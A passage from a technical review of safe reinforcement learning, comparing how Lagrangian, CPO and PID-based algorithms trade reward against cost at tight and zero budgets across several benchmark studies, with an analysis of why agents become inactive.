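TRPO-Lagrangian met the budget in all three libraries, but its return ranged from 0.33 to 0.72. The older Safety Starter Agents version of PPO-Lagrangian was safer and better at the task than the SafePO version. If two points on a curve come from different libraries, the gap between them may be due more to differences in code than to differences in budget.

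### A budget of 20 for every task

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) mainly studies how an agent can learn a safety constraint from feedback about which of two episodes is safer. As a reference, Li, Ruan and Geng also trained PPO-Lagrangian with access to the true costs. In their main experiments, they chose a budget for each task, using 5 on three Velocity tasks, 20 on Goal, 35 on Push and 40 on Button. They then repeated the experiments with a budget of 20 on every task.

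For PPO-Lagrangian, this provides two budgets on each of several tasks:

| Task | Lower budget | Return, cost | Higher budget | Return, cost | Return lost at the lower budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2619, 4.82 | 20 | 2803, 20.78 | 7% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3057, 4.88 | 20 | 3075, 19.54 | 1% |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5876, 5.03 | 20 | 6248, 19.68 | 6% |
| Push | 20 | 1.81, 19.82 | 35 | 4.77, 36.17 | 62% |

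Cutting the budget by three quarters barely reduced the return on the Velocity tasks, but cutting it by less than half eliminated most of the return on Push. On Goal, the agent kept a return of 23.50 because the budget was already 20. PPO-Lagrangian still earned 38% of its earlier return on Push, so Li and colleagues overstate the fall there when they report that returns on both Push and Button fell to near zero for all the methods they tested.

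On Push, a robot that followed the policy trained at a budget of 35 in 55% of episodes and stood still in the rest would have an average cost of 19.8 and an average return of 2.61. PPO-Lagrangian trained for a budget of 20 had the same average cost but a return of only 1.81. Li and colleagues give ranges of ±0.67 for the return and ±5.00 for the cost at the budget of 35. At the unfavourable end of both ranges, mixing that policy with standing still would give a return of 1.97, which is still above 1.81. Li and colleagues give no range for the agent trained at 20, so the size of the shortfall is uncertain. If the averages are right, at least 0.8 of the lost return comes from training rather than from the budget.

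A similar case occurs on Goal, where RLSF, which learns its own estimate of cost from feedback, greatly overestimated how dangerous behaviour was. Its agent therefore in effect trained under a much tighter budget than 20, and ended with a return of 5.78 and a cost of 8.20. Mixing the PPO-Lagrangian policy with standing still would give a return of about 9.3 at that cost. The optimal frontier can never fall below such a mixture, but the measured curve does here as the effective constraint becomes stricter.

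### Choosing a budget for each task

Li and colleagues defend separate budgets for each task, arguing that a uniform budget is often uninformative because it can be too loose to affect an easy task or too tight for a hard one to be feasible. If all methods earn almost no reward, comparing them doesn't show which are better.

The Push results only partly support this. At a budget of 20, PPO-Lagrangian had a return of 1.81 and a cost of 19.82, the paper's own method had 1.77 and 20.66, and PPO-BT had 1.90 and 28.2. PPO-Lagrangian met the budget, so the task was feasible in the usual sense. The returns were similar, but PPO-BT exceeded the budget by a wide margin while the other two roughly met it, which is the sort of difference a safety benchmark should reveal. At a budget of 35, the returns were further apart, at 4.77, 3.20 and 4.09 for the three methods in the same order, so the looser budget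 did help to separate them by task performance.

Still, adjusting the budget until methods earn a reasonable return moves the comparison to budgets where current methods already work. On Button, the chosen budget of 40 allows an unsafe event on 4% of steps, more than the usual 2.5%. The return of 8.96 at that budget does not show that the same algorithm does far worse when the budget is halved to 20. If a new method fixed the problem at 20, a table with results only for 40 might not show it.

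Tomilin and colleagues also choose the default budgets in HASARD by experiment, so that each task is a substantial challenge but leaves some margin for error. This is a sensible way to compare algorithms. Reporting results at both the chosen budget and at least one much lower budget would be more useful to a designer who needs to know how much reward would be lost under a strict safety requirement.

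### Penalties and budgets in HASARD

Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO-Lagrangian with PPOCost on HASARD, running each method for 500 million steps with five seeds. PPOCost treats cost as negative reward, so its penalty is fixed. In Remedy Rush, the agent collects health items and incurs cost for picking up harmful ones. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at moving enemies and incurs cost when it kills neutral characters.

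| Task and level | Fixed penalty: return, cost | PPO-Lagrangian: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remedy Rush 1 | 28.21, 6.75 | 36.37, 5.25 |
| Remedy Rush 2 | 0.01, 0.03 | 28.75, 5.72 |
| Remedy Rush 3 | 0.01, 0.02 | 8.02, 9.74 |
| Collateral Damage 1 | 68.71, 24.04 | 29.09, 5.61 |
| Collateral Damage 2 | 21.86, 8.19 | 18.87, 5.61 |
| Collateral Damage 3 | 3.93, 1.35 | 12.22, 5.29 |

The fixed penalty produced very different levels of safety across tasks. On the first level of Collateral Damage, the agent earned 87% of the return and incurred 59% of the cost of an agent that ignores cost. On the second level of Remedy Rush, it collected almost nothing. This supports Ray and colleagues' complaint about fixed penalties.

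A fixed-penalty sweep can also give a misleading curve. On the second level of Remedy Rush, the PPO-Lagrangian agent earned 28.75 at a cost of 5.72, which beats doing almost nothing under any penalty below about 5 per unit of cost. If PPOCost, the fixed-penalty agent, subtracts one unit of reward for each unit of cost, as its description suggests, the PPO-Lagrangian agent would have a penalised score of about 23, while PPOCost scored roughly zero on the objective it was trained on. PPOCost therefore got stuck far from the best policy for its own penalty, and using its return to measure how much reward must be given up for safety would greatly overestimate that amount.

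On the first level of Collateral Damage, by contrast, the fixed-penalty agent has the better penalised score, about 45 against 23. It earned more reward than the other agent but incurred more than four times the cost.

Tomilin and colleagues also retrained PPO-Lagrangian on the first level of the tasks with one higher and one lower budget. Stricter budgets lowered the return, but in some tasks not in proportion to the change in budget. This would be expected if the tasks have differently shaped frontiers, although differences in training could produce the same pattern. They say PPO-Lagrangian kept to its budget throughout this test, but elsewhere in the paper they say its constantly changing multiplier prevents it from satisfying the constraint consistently. Its returns should therefore be interpreted alongside measured costs here too.

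One of the other methods, PPOSauté, includes the remaining safety budget in the agent's observations. This resembles a budget-conditioned policy, but the experiment used only the default budgets, so the results don't give a trade-off curve. Even with this information, the agent often failed to stay within its budget or use it well. On the third level of Volcanic Venture, where the agent has to avoid lava, its cost was 246.80, compared with 52.54 for PPO-Lagrangian. On the third level of Collateral Damage, it kept its cost to 2.76 but earned a return of only 2.74.

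Training can change the measured return even when the algorithm and budget stay the same. PPOPID is a Lagrangian method that sets its multiplier with a feedback controller of a kind common in engineering. On the third level of Remedy Rush, Tomilin and colleagues obtained these results:

| Training of PPOPID | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 300 million steps on level 3 | 6.65 | 3.89 |
| 500 million steps on level 3 | 13.51 | 5.14 |
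| 100 million steps on each level in turn | 18.82 | 4.90 |

Longer training doubled the return, with a modest rise in cost. Starting on the easier levels nearly tripled it without adding training steps. On Collateral Damage, the same change raised the return from 11.46 to 15.32 at almost the same cost. The first agent's return on Remedy Rush was therefore far below what is possible at a cost of about 5. In a curve plotted from agents trained that way, much of this shortfall would have looked like an effect of the budget.

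## What happens when the budget is set to zero

The lowest budget in the comparisons so far was 5. Where the hazards don't move, an agent can meet a budget of zero by staying where it starts. But on the harder navigation tasks, many agents trained with a budget of zero still entered hazards, and they earned less reward than a motionless robot would.

### Eleven algorithms on eight tasks

Wagner and colleagues developed SB-TRPO for budgets of zero and compared it with eleven existing algorithms. They used six navigation tasks at level 2, with the Point and Car robots, and two Velocity tasks, Hopper and Swimmer. They set the budget of every existing algorithm to zero and trained each agent for 20 million steps, with five random seeds.

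RCPO and CPPO-PID are Lagrangian methods, like PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian. PCPO and C-TRPO work within a trust region, as CPO does, and C-TRPO reshapes that region to contain only safe policies. CUP and FOCOPS compute an update and then project it. CUP projects onto policies it estimates to be within budget, while FOCOPS projects onto policies the network can represent. P3O and C3PO add a penalty for excess cost to PPO's objective.

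For each task, the table below gives the existing algorithm with the lowest average cost and the one with the highest average return.

| Task | Lowest cost | Its return | Highest return | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Push | 5.8 (CPO) | −1.6 | 0.3 (P3O) | 15 |
| Car Push | 4.2 (CPO) | −1.4 | 0.38 (P3O) | 28 |
| Point Button | 5.8 (CPO) | −3.2 | 9.9 (FOCOPS) | 88 |
| Point Goal | 7.3 (C3PO) | −0.06 | 7.2 (CUP) | 110 |
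| Car Goal | 8.5 (C-TRPO) | −2.1 | 6.1 (CUP) | 110 |
| Car Circle | 0.53 (C3PO) | 5.1 | 13 (TRPO-Lagrangian) | 18 |
| Swimmer Velocity | 0.016 (CPO) | −3.8 | 110 (P3O) | 0.22 |
| Hopper Velocity | 0.0 (CPO) | 880 | 1,700 (P3O) | 8.9 |

On the Push, Button and Goal tasks, none of the eleven algorithms brought its average cost below 4, and the one with the lowest cost on each task had a negative return. On Button, some of the cost may come from gremlins, which are moving obstacles that can hit a stationary robot. On Goal and Push, a robot that never moves should have a return of 0 and a cost of 0. CPO's agents on Car Push did worse than that, with a return below 0 and a cost above 0.

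Some of the other algorithms behaved as if they were barely constrained. With a budget of zero, CUP's agents incurred a cost of 110 on both Goal tasks, more than four times the usual budget of 25.

These figures are averages over the last 50 episodes of training. The random noise in an agent's actions during training can push a robot into a hazard it would otherwise avoid, so the same policies might be somewhat safer without it. The eleven algorithms also provide slightly fewer than eleven independent pieces of evidence, because TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO have identical results on Point Button and Car Goal, down to the standard deviations. Either the two behaved identically or one set of numbers is a copy of the other.

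### Worse than standing still on Point Goal

Average return and cost do not show how often an episode is entirely safe, so Wagner and colleagues report two further measures. The safety probability is the share of episodes that end with zero cost. The safe reward is the average return over all episodes, except that a violating episode contributes 0 whatever its return:

safe reward = (1/N) × Σ Rᵢ · 1[Cᵢ = 0].

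Here N is the number of episodes, Rᵢ and Cᵢ are the return and cost of episode i, and the last factor is 1 if that cost is zero and 0 otherwise. An agent that gets a return of 10 in every episode but incurs cost in four out of ten has a safety probability of 0.6 and a safe reward of 6. Wagner and colleagues have also used a version that averages only the safe episodes, which would give this agent 10.

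The table shows six of the algorithms on Point Goal, again with a budget of zero. The last column gives the average cost of a violating episode, calculated by dividing the average cost over all episodes by the share that violate the budget.

| Algorithm | Return | Cost | Safety probability | Cost per violating episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | 0.88 | about 70 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 0.86 | about 70 |
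| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 0.79 | about 80 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 0.47 | about 80 |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 0.17 | about 110 |
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.15 | about 130 |

CPO's average cost was 9.3, but six episodes out of seven had no cost, and the seventh had a cost of about 70. When these agents failed, they spent a long time in unsafe contact.

The negative returns show that CPO and C-TRPO moved away from the goal rather than standing still. In videos of the similar Car Goal task, they kept away from the area containing the goals and hazards. Moving away apparently did not keep them out of hazards altogether. Li and colleagues also found a negative return with a nonzero cost on Button, where their RLSF agent had a return of −2.73 and a cost of 3.37 with a nominal budget of 20.

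TRPO-Lagrangian's agents earned far less return than was achievable at the cost they incurred. A robot that used the FOCOPS policy in 19% of episodes and stood still in the rest would have the same average cost, 17, but a return of about 1.3 instead of 0.11. It would also complete 84% of episodes without a violation, compared with 79%. The same calculation shows that CPO and C-TRPO fell short too, so the low returns in the table don't show how much return must be given up for safety. Neither this mixed policy nor TRPO-Lagrangian meets a budget of zero, and these results cannot establish the best achievable return at exactly zero cost on this task.

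When returns are negative, violating the constraint can raise an agent's safe reward, because violating episodes contribute 0. CPO's safe reward on Point Goal is therefore about −1.3, slightly better than its return of −1.5. If the agent had violated the constraint in every episode, its safe reward would have risen to 0.

### Tasks where agents did reach zero

On Hopper Velocity, CPO had a return of 880, with a cost of 0.0 and a safety probability of 1.0. C-TRPO also had a cost of 0.0, but its return was only 6.9. C-TRPO's inactivity on this task is a failure of training, since CPO learned a policy with the same measured level of safety and more than a hundred times the return.

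The Hopper results also give a rough picture of the trade-off near zero cost. CUP had a return of 1,400 at a cost of 0.43, and P3O had 1,700 at a cost of 8.9. Return rises by about 1,200 per unit of cost from CPO to CUP and by about 35 from CUP to P3O, as expected from a concave frontier. These slopes are only indicative, because the three points come from different algorithms with the same budget and CPO's return varied by ±185.

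Violations on Hopper were also much smaller than on Point Goal, although both tasks give a cost of 1 for each unsafe step. CUP exceeded the speed limit in 28% of Hopper episodes, with an average cost of 0.43 across all episodes, so a violating episode had only about one and a half unsafe steps on average. An agent that goes slightly too fast can correct itself within a step or two. CUP's average cost per violating episode was roughly eighty times as high on Point Goal.

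On Swimmer Velocity, P3O had by far the highest return of the algorithms in the table's extremes, 110, at a cost of 0.22. CPO had a lower cost, 0.016, but its agents sometimes swam backwards and its return was −3.8. On Car Circle, CPO's agents moved back and forth near the centre and earned 0.96, while C3PO earned 5.1 at a lower average cost. Algorithms with the same budget therefore differed greatly in how much of the task they did, even where they could reach costs near zero.

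### Raising the budget to 15

Wagner and colleagues retrained four of the algorithms on four tasks with a budget of 15, to address the objection that these algorithms were never meant for a budget of zero. Each cell below gives the safe reward and then the safety probability.

| Algorithm | Car Circle, d = 0 | Car Circle, d = 15 | Point Goal, d = 0 | Point Goal, d = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.96, 0.99 | 8.3, 0.54 | −1.3, 0.86 | 0.29, 0.69 |
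| C-TRPO | 0.54, 0.97 | 11, 0.69 | −2.2, 0.88 | 1.2, 0.66 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11, 0.81 | 6.8, 0.44 | 0.09, 0.79 | −0.18, 0.82 |
| RCPO | 10, 0.90 | 9.4, 0.61 | −0.01, 0.85 | 1.0, 0.71 |

Wagner and colleagues conclude that the looser budget did not substantially improve rewards on the easy tasks. On Car Circle, this holds for TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO, whose safe rewards fell, but not for CPO, whose safe reward rose almost ninefold, or C-TRPO, whose safe reward rose twentyfold.

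The declines in safe reward for TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO are a little misleading. Dividing the safe reward by the safety probability gives the average return in safe episodes alone. At a budget of zero, this was about 14 for TRPO-Lagrangian, 11 for RCPO, and 1 or less for CPO and C-TRPO. At a budget of 15, it was between 15 and 16 for all four algorithms. All four therefore did better in their safe episodes at a budget of 15 than at zero. TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO had lower safe rewards at 15 because they completed fewer episodes safely.

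On Point Goal, three of the four agents moved from a negative safe reward to a small positive one, and their share of violating episodes roughly doubled or more. CPO's share rose from 14% to 31%. TRPO-Lagrangian hardly changed. On Point Push, all four moved from negative safe rewards to positive ones of at most 0.48 and became less safe. The looser budget led these agents to attempt the task, but they still performed poorly.

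The comparison is least informative on Swimmer Velocity. When the budget was raised to 15, CPO's safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.001, and those of TRPO-Lagrangian and RCPO fell to zero. Their safe rewards at that budget are therefore practically zero by definition, whatever their raw returns. An agent that exceeds the speed limit on 15 steps of every episode is within its budget, yet its safety probability is 0. Raw returns and costs would show what the agents gained from the additional budget, but the comparison includes only safety probability and safe reward.

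A budget of 15 is also much looser on some of these tasks than on others. Wagner and colleagues estimate that agents need to incur a cost of around 17 to make progress on the hardest navigation tasks, around 10 on Point Push, and well below 1 on the Circle and Velocity tasks. By that estimate, 15 is still somewhat tight for the hardest navigation tasks and extremely generous for Swimmer. A budget of 1 on Swimmer and Car Circle would have better tested whether a small allowance restores the reward.

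### Default settings

Wagner and colleagues' paper proposes a competitor to the eleven algorithms, so they have an interest in the outcome. They ran the existing algorithms with the SafePO library's default settings and a budget of zero. Settings that work at the usual budget of 25 may not work at zero, where the multiplier cannot fall once it has risen. Both PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian used an initial multiplier of 0.001 and a multiplier learning rate of 0.035, and different values might have produced a better agent.

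The researchers tried several values of SB-TRPO's one new setting before choosing one for all tasks. They also allowed it 50 iterations of the numerical procedure that computes each policy update, while TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO and C-TRPO had 15. None of this suggests that they deliberately handicapped the other algorithms, and baselines are commonly run with default settings. But the results show how the baselines perform at a zero budget without tuning for it, which may be well short of what they can do.

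Insufficient training is a less likely explanation. According to Wagner and colleagues, the existing algorithms had levelled off by the end of the 20 million steps. An earlier study that trained for three times as many steps found much the same weakness in Lagrangian methods.

### Pushing a box with no permitted cost

In *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023), Yang, Zhou and colleagues lowered Safety Gym's usual budget of 25 to zero on six Push tasks. They used the Point, Car and Ant robots and their own robot, Mass, which can move in any direction. They trained CPO and the two Lagrangian methods for 60 million steps, or 10 million on the Ant, with four seeds. They then tested each policy for 50 episodes without random noise in its actions. An episode ended as a success when the box reached the goal.

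| Task | PPO-Lagrangian: success, cost | TRPO-Lagrangian: success, cost | CPO: success, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassPush1 | 1%, 1.41 | 5%, 0.00 | 11%, 28.00 |
| PointPush1 | 0%, 8.34 | 8%, 1.39 | 77%, 5.04 |
| CarPush1 | 2%, 2.28 | 11%, 3.64 | 83%, 14.44 |
| AntPush1 | 0%, 0.00 | 0%, 0.00 | 2%, 9.35 |
| PointPush2 | 3%, 4.81 | 2%, 4.73 | 40%, 27.40 |
| CarPush2 | 1%, 54.02 | 0%, 7.28 | 38%, 41.58 |

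PPO-Lagrangian never succeeded in more than 3% of episodes, and TRPO-Lagrangian never in more than 11%. In a second test, where each episode ran for 1,000 steps with a new goal after each success, PPO-Lagrangian's returns ranged from −7.62 to 0.24 and TRPO-Lagrangian's from −0.39 to 0.68. On most tasks they had a positive cost as well. Only on AntPush1 did both do what one would expect of an agent with a budget of zero and no idea how to use it, with no successes and no cost. (Individual cost figures are noisy: on CarPush2, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 54.02 in the first test and 4.16 in the second.)

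Yang and colleagues say the stricter budget made the Lagrangian methods much worse, and they blame unstable training. But they compare their results with earlier work at a budget of 25, not with their own runs at that budget. The Lagrangian methods may have been poor at Push even at 25. In the Safety-Gymnasium results at that budget, PPO-Lagrangian kept only a quarter of PPO's return on Push, although TRPO-Lagrangian kept three quarters. The stricter budget therefore explains TRPO-Lagrangian's failure better than PPO-Lagrangian's.

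With a budget of zero, Wagner and colleagues and Yang and colleagues got opposite results for CPO. Wagner and colleagues' agents gave up the task on level 2 of Point Push, with a return of −1.6 and a cost of 5.8. Yang and colleagues' agents largely ignored the constraint on the same task in the older suite, with a return of 2.05 and a cost of 32.63. The two groups used different code and different amounts of training, and Yang and colleagues describe contact with the pillar as free of cost, although it normally carries one at level 2. Any of these differences could have contributed. The older CPO code was also less safe on PointGoal1 at a budget of 25, so the difference in code is a plausible part of the explanation.

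Yang and colleagues also proposed their own method, in which a path planner steers the robot around known obstacles. It succeeded in 57% of PointPush2 episodes and 58% of CarPush2 episodes, at costs of 0.00 and 0.25. The comparison is uneven because the planner has information about obstacles that the other methods must learn to use. Still, the results show that an agent can succeed far more often than the Lagrangian agents did at almost no cost. In ten trials with a real robot arm that had to push a box around marked hazards, a TRPO-Lagrangian policy incurred no cost but never got the box to the goal, while the planner-based method succeeded in eight, also without cost.

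### Agents that keep their reward at a budget of 5

A tight budget does not always destroy performance. Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, tested five existing off-policy algorithms, which learn from a stored record of past experience as well as from their latest actions. TD3-Lag and SAC-Lag are Lagrangian versions of two standard off-policy algorithms, and TD3-PID and SAC-PID set the multiplier in the same way as PPOPID. CVPO alternates between working out what a better policy within the budget would do and training the network to imitate it. The budgets were 25, 15 and 5, with five seeds and 100 test episodes for each. These are the returns and costs on PointGoal1:

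| Algorithm | d = 25 | d = 15 | d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-Lag | 23.5, 24.1 | 23.9, 15.8 | 22.7, 4.1 |
| TD3-PID | 23.9, 23.1 | 24.4, 11.5 | 22.8, 3.4 |
| CVPO | 26.8, 24.9 | 26.4, 17.8 | 25.8, 7.3 |
| SAC-Lag | 20.6, 21.3 | 17.5, 11.7 | 17.6, 5.1 |
| SAC-PID | 26.2, 26.5 | 15.0, 8.7 | 11.4, 2.9 |

When the budget fell from 25 to 5, TD3-Lag's return dropped by only 3%, and its cost stayed within the lower budget. TD3-PID's return dropped by 5%, and SAC-PID's dropped by more than half. TD3-PID had a return of 22.8 at a cost of 3.4, while SAC-PID had a return of 11.4 at almost the same cost. A higher return was therefore possible at that cost, so most of SAC-PID's loss comes from training rather than from the lower budget.

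Hopper Velocity showed the reverse pattern. Four of the five algorithms exceeded a budget of 5. Tightening the budget to 5 made TD3-Lag far less safe, with a cost of 390, compared with 7 at a budget of 15 and 73 at a budget of 25. CPO reached a cost of 0.0 on the same task in the experiments by Wagner and colleagues, so the difficulty lies with the algorithms and their settings, not the speed limit.

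Liu and colleagues were also testing baselines against their own method, so they had no reason to exaggerate the baselines' performance on PointGoal1. But level 1 is easier than the level 2 tasks in the zero-budget comparison, and an average cost of 3.4 could still mean violations in a substantial share of episodes. On Hopper, return rose more over the first half-unit of cost than over the next eight. Return on PointGoal1 could also drop steeply between a cost of 3.4 and zero, a range below the lowest budget they tried.

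## Why agents become inactive

Standing still is the best policy at a zero budget only if every useful action risks incurring a cost. On Hopper Velocity and PointGoal1, some agents earned good returns at little or no cost while others gave up most of their reward, so training itself must lead some agents away from the task. The likely causes are that Lagrangian methods raise a penalty they can never lower at a zero budget, that CPO ignores reward when it cannot meet the budget, and that agents avoiding hazards get no practice at passing them.

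### A penalty that can only rise

After each batch of episodes, a Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier in proportion to the gap between the average cost C and the budget d:

new λ = max(0, λ + η(C − d)),

where η is a step size. OmniSafe, another library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, uses this rule. At d = 0 the bracket is never negative, so the multiplier can rise or stay where it is, but it cannot fall.

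Suppose the multiplier starts at almost zero, η is 0.035, and the cost falls in a straight line from 20 to 0 over 100 updates. The average cost is 10, so the multiplier rises by 0.035 × 10 × 100 = 35. It then stays there while the cost is zero, and any later accident raises it further.

The code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* scores each action by

(A_R − λA_C) / (1 + λ),

where A_R and A_C estimate how much more reward and cost the action brings than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. OmniSafe's version of PPO-Lagrangian does the same. Reward therefore has a weight of 1/(1 + λ), which is 1/36 at λ = 35. The division stops updates from growing along with the multiplier, but cost still counts 35 times as much as reward. In TRPO-Lagrangian the division has practically no effect, because the trust region sets the size of each update and only the direction matters.

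SafePO updates the multiplier with the Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient steps. Adam divides each step by a running estimate of the size of past gradients, so a steady cost of 20 and a steady cost of 0.2 both raise the multiplier by about 0.035 per update. The table shows the same run with plain steps and with Adam at its usual settings.

| Update | Cost | λ, plain steps | Weight on reward | λ, Adam | Weight on reward |
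|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 25 | 15 | 15.3 | 6% | 0.9 | 54% |
| 50 | 10 | 26.3 | 4% | 1.6 | 38% |
| 75 | 5 | 32.8 | 3% | 2.2 | 32% |
| 100 | 0 | 35.0 | 3% | 2.5 | 29% |

With Adam, the multiplier ends at about 2.5 instead of 35. It still cannot fall at a zero budget, because Adam averages past costs and none of them is negative. It can also rise much further in a longer run. SafePO updates the multiplier once per epoch, so a steady positive cost would take it to about 35 over the 1,000 epochs that Wagner and colleagues trained for. Their TRPO-Lagrangian agents still had a cost of 17 on Point Goal when training stopped, so their multiplier was probably still rising.

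### How a positive budget lets the penalty fall

Now suppose the budget is 25 and the cost falls from 45 to 25 over 100 updates. With plain steps, the multiplier again ends at 35. If the agent then stops moving and its cost drops to zero, each update subtracts 0.035 × 25 = 0.875, and the multiplier returns to zero after 40 updates. The agent is then no longer penalized for cost and has an incentive to try the task again, so inactivity tends to be temporary at this budget.

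A budget slightly above zero helps much less because the multiplier falls slowly. It can rise quickly when the cost is high, but each plain step can lower it by at most ηd. At d = 1, going from 35 to zero takes at least 1,000 updates, which is as long as Wagner and colleagues' entire training run. At d = 0.1, it takes at least 10,000.

Whether an agent becomes inactive depends heavily on the value at which the multiplier stops. The three-route robot takes the long route at λ = 2.5 but stands still at λ = 35 because λ is then above its threshold of 30.

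Adding the riskless detour, which has a return of 4, changes the best policy, but the robot may still not learn it. The detour scores higher than standing still at every multiplier, but a robot that has only half learned it might have a return of 2 and a cost of 0.1. That scores 1.75 at λ = 2.5 and −1.5 at λ = 35. At the higher multiplier, the robot's early attempts score worse than standing still, so training discourages them before they become safe.

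According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a large starting value or step size for the Lagrange multiplier may lead to low reward, while small values may lead to constraint violations. At a zero budget, the multiplier also cannot fall below its starting value. Wagner and colleagues started at 0.001, so a high starting value does not explain their agents' inactivity.

### Inactivity without a rising penalty

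Agents can lose the reward for reasons other than a multiplier that cannot fall. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) compared multipliers adjusted during training with fixed ones. They chose each fixed value to suit the budget, from a sweep of 25 values between 0.1 and 10. They trained PPO agents for 35 million steps with ten seeds. The table gives return and cost for the Point robot on three level 1 tasks.

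| Task | d = 10, fixed λ | d = 10, adjusted λ | d = 25, fixed λ | d = 25, adjusted λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 5.80, 8.49 | 6.62, 9.06 | 23.80, 25.48 | 22.83, 25.52 |
| Button | 0.28, 11.39 | 0.47, 7.78 | 3.79, 14.11 | 5.59, 26.73 |
| Push | 0.88, 11.88 | 0.59, 8.88 | 4.96, 28.05 | 4.38, 25.35 |

At a budget of 10, where an adjusted multiplier can fall as well as rise, agents with a fixed multiplier were nearly as inactive on Button and Push as those with an adjusted one. A strong penalty throughout training is therefore enough to make agents nearly inactive on these tasks, even if the penalty never increases.

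On Goal, these PPO agents lose reward mostly because training failed to find a better policy. Liu and colleagues' TD3-Lag agents earned a return of 22.7 on the same task at a cost of 4.1, more than three times the PPO agents' return at less than half their cost.

TRPO-Lagrangian agents stayed active on Car Circle in the zero-budget experiments, with a return of 13, even though their multiplier could not fall either. Whether a high multiplier makes an agent inactive seems to depend on how much cost the agent incurs while learning the task.

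### What PID control changes

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat the multiplier as a controller meant to hold cost at the budget. The standard update is a form of integral control, because the multiplier is a running total of past excess cost. Integral control reacts late. By the time cost has fallen to the budget, the multiplier has grown so large that cost keeps falling. The multiplier then shrinks, and cost eventually rises above the budget again. In their experiment on one Doggo task with a budget of 200, cost and the multiplier oscillated throughout training.

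They added a proportional term, which responds to the current excess, and a derivative term, which responds to a rise in cost. In the form that Spoor and colleagues use, the multiplier is

λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·D).

I is the running total of C − d and cannot go below zero. D is the latest rise in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The three K values are hyperparameters. In the FSRL library, setting K_P and K_D to zero gives the standard update.

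At d = 0, the proportional term becomes zero when the cost reaches zero, and the derivative term becomes zero once the cost stops rising. The total I cannot fall, because every amount added to it is zero or more, so the multiplier can fall a little but never below K_I·I. With Wagner and colleagues' settings of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1, the multiplier in the example run peaks at about 10.1 and stays at 10 from the end of the run.

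PID control may still reduce the damage. The proportional term acts immediately, so the cost may fall sooner and accumulate to a smaller total. If the cost fell to zero in 50 updates instead of 100, the multiplier would end at 5. But the main benefit Stooke and colleagues demonstrated, damping oscillations around the budget, matters less when the budget is zero because the cost cannot drop below it.

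Wagner and colleagues report mixed results for CPPO-PID. On Point Goal, it had a return of −2.3, compared with 0.11 for TRPO-Lagrangian, and both had a cost of 17. On Hopper Velocity, CPPO-PID did far better, with a return of 1,000 and a cost of 0.081, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 160 and a cost of 2.1.

Spoor and colleagues' PID agents had a return of 22.34 on PointGoal1 at a budget of 10, compared with 6.62 for the standard update, but the PID agents' cost was 27.47, nearly three times the budget. They set both K_P and K_I to 0.0001 and gave the standard update a step size of 0.035. The PID multiplier therefore probably rose too slowly to enforce the budget, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether PID control itself prevents inactivity.

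### Recovery steps in CPO

CPO has no multiplier that builds up over training, yet its agents were among the least active at a zero budget. If no policy in the trust region meets the budget, idealised CPO takes a recovery step, choosing the policy in that region with the lowest expected cost, regardless of return.

In Wagner and colleagues' two-state example, the agent chooses *a* in the first state with probability x, which takes it to the second state. There it makes the risky choice, *a* again, with probability y. The return is proportional to x and the expected cost to xy, so the agent should raise x to 1 and lower y to 0.

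The only goal of a recovery step is to lower xy, where x is the probability that the agent goes where the mistake is possible and y is the probability that it then makes the mistake. Lowering either one lowers xy, so the agent becomes less likely to make the mistake but also less likely to go where it is possible. Wagner and colleagues prove that a recovery step never raises x. If an update raised x, another update could make the same change to y and leave x unchanged. That second update would have a lower cost and stay closer to the current policy, so the recovery step would use it instead.

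The agent in this example also never leaves recovery. CPO measures the distance between policies by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the new policy rules out an action that the old one sometimes takes, so no single update can bring x or y to zero. Some expected cost therefore always remains, and no policy that an update can reach meets the budget.

One can work out how much return the agent loses if the steps are very small and the discount factor is close to 1. The trust region then makes x fall at a rate proportional to xy(1 − x) and y at a rate proportional to y(1 − y). Dividing one rate by the other and integrating shows that, by the time y is close to zero, the odds x/(1 − x) have shrunk by a factor of 1 − y₀, where y₀ is the starting value of y. For an agent that starts with x = 0.5, this gives:

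| Starting chance of *a* in the second state | Final chance of entering the second state |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 |

The more dangerous the agent's initial behaviour in the second state, the more it learns to avoid that state. By the end of training, it has learned to act safely there but rarely visits the state.

A Lagrangian agent can recover from inactivity. If each success adds 1 to the reward and each mistake adds 1 to the cost, an agent with x successes and y mistakes per success has a penalised score of x(1 − λy). More successes therefore raise the score when y is below 1/λ, which is 0.4 at λ = 2.5 and about 0.03 at λ = 35.

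### How often CPO pursues reward

In practice, CPO estimates its cost from a batch of episodes, so a batch without violations appears to meet a zero budget. Each of Wagner and colleagues' batches had 20,000 steps, or 20 full episodes on Point Goal. Near the end of training, CPO completed 86% of Point Goal episodes without a violation. If violations are independent across episodes, only about 5% of batches (0.86²⁰) contain none. In the other 95%, CPO ignores reward unless it can find a small update that it expects to remove all the measured cost.

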